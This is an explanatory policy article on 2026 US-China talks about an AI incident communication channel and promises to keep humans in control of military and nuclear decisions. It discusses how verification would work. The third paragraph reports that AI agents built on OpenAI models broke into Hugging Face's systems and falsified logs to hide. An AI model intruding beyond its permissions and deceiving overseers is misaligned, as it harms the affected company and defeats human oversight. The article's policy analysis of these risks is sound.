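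At the end of the visit, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is almost identical but uses "AI". Neither text defines "incident". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

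In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the US and China each still need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting nuclear command.

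A recent case shows why domestic reporting matters. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese port instead, Washington could have gone a week without any information to give Beijing, even with a perfect line of communication.

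Beijing would also have to believe the message, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also say it was an accident. Washington could make the claim more convincing by handing over a list of the computers the agents had entered and a way to shut the agents down, but this would reveal something about how the agents work. Triolo therefore thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

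Bessent said on 10 November that the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the next round of talks was set for 27 November. No account of the results seems to have appeared by early December, and it isn't publicly known whether the channel is working. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The refused call of 2023 supports this argument, since a line that officials use every month for small matters is harder to ignore than one used only in emergencies.

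### Promises of human control

Governments have also promised that people, not software, will make the most serious decisions. These promises differ in scope and formality.

| Date | Who promised | What humans must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons | Joint paper for a UN conference |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments after a meeting |
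| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Major military operations | Bessent's remarks on television |

The last promise, the broadest and vaguest, is a reported agreement between Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

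*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, asks whether approving an entire operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Trump personally ordered the attack on Iran, so a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in a day would satisfy Bessent's promise about major operations before anyone had looked at a single target. An automatic air-defence missile that shot down one aircraft could start a war, yet it might not break the promise either, because one missile is hardly a major operation.

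TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether a colonel read a recommendation before approving it. The nuclear promise is also hard to verify, but this matters less because leaders have their own strong reasons to keep a computer from starting a nuclear war and may keep the promise without inspections. They have much less reason to slow down ordinary targeting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does, and American doctrine has a similar aim.

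On the day Trump and Xi met, they issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Liao wants clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, and says there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Negotiators could begin with a scenario in which uncrewed Chinese and American boats collide at night near Taiwan. They could agree that neither side's software may open fire in response, that a named officer must call the other side within 15 minutes, and that both sides will keep the boats' recordings for a joint review. Each government could then check the other's account against the recordings, although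 either could still lie.
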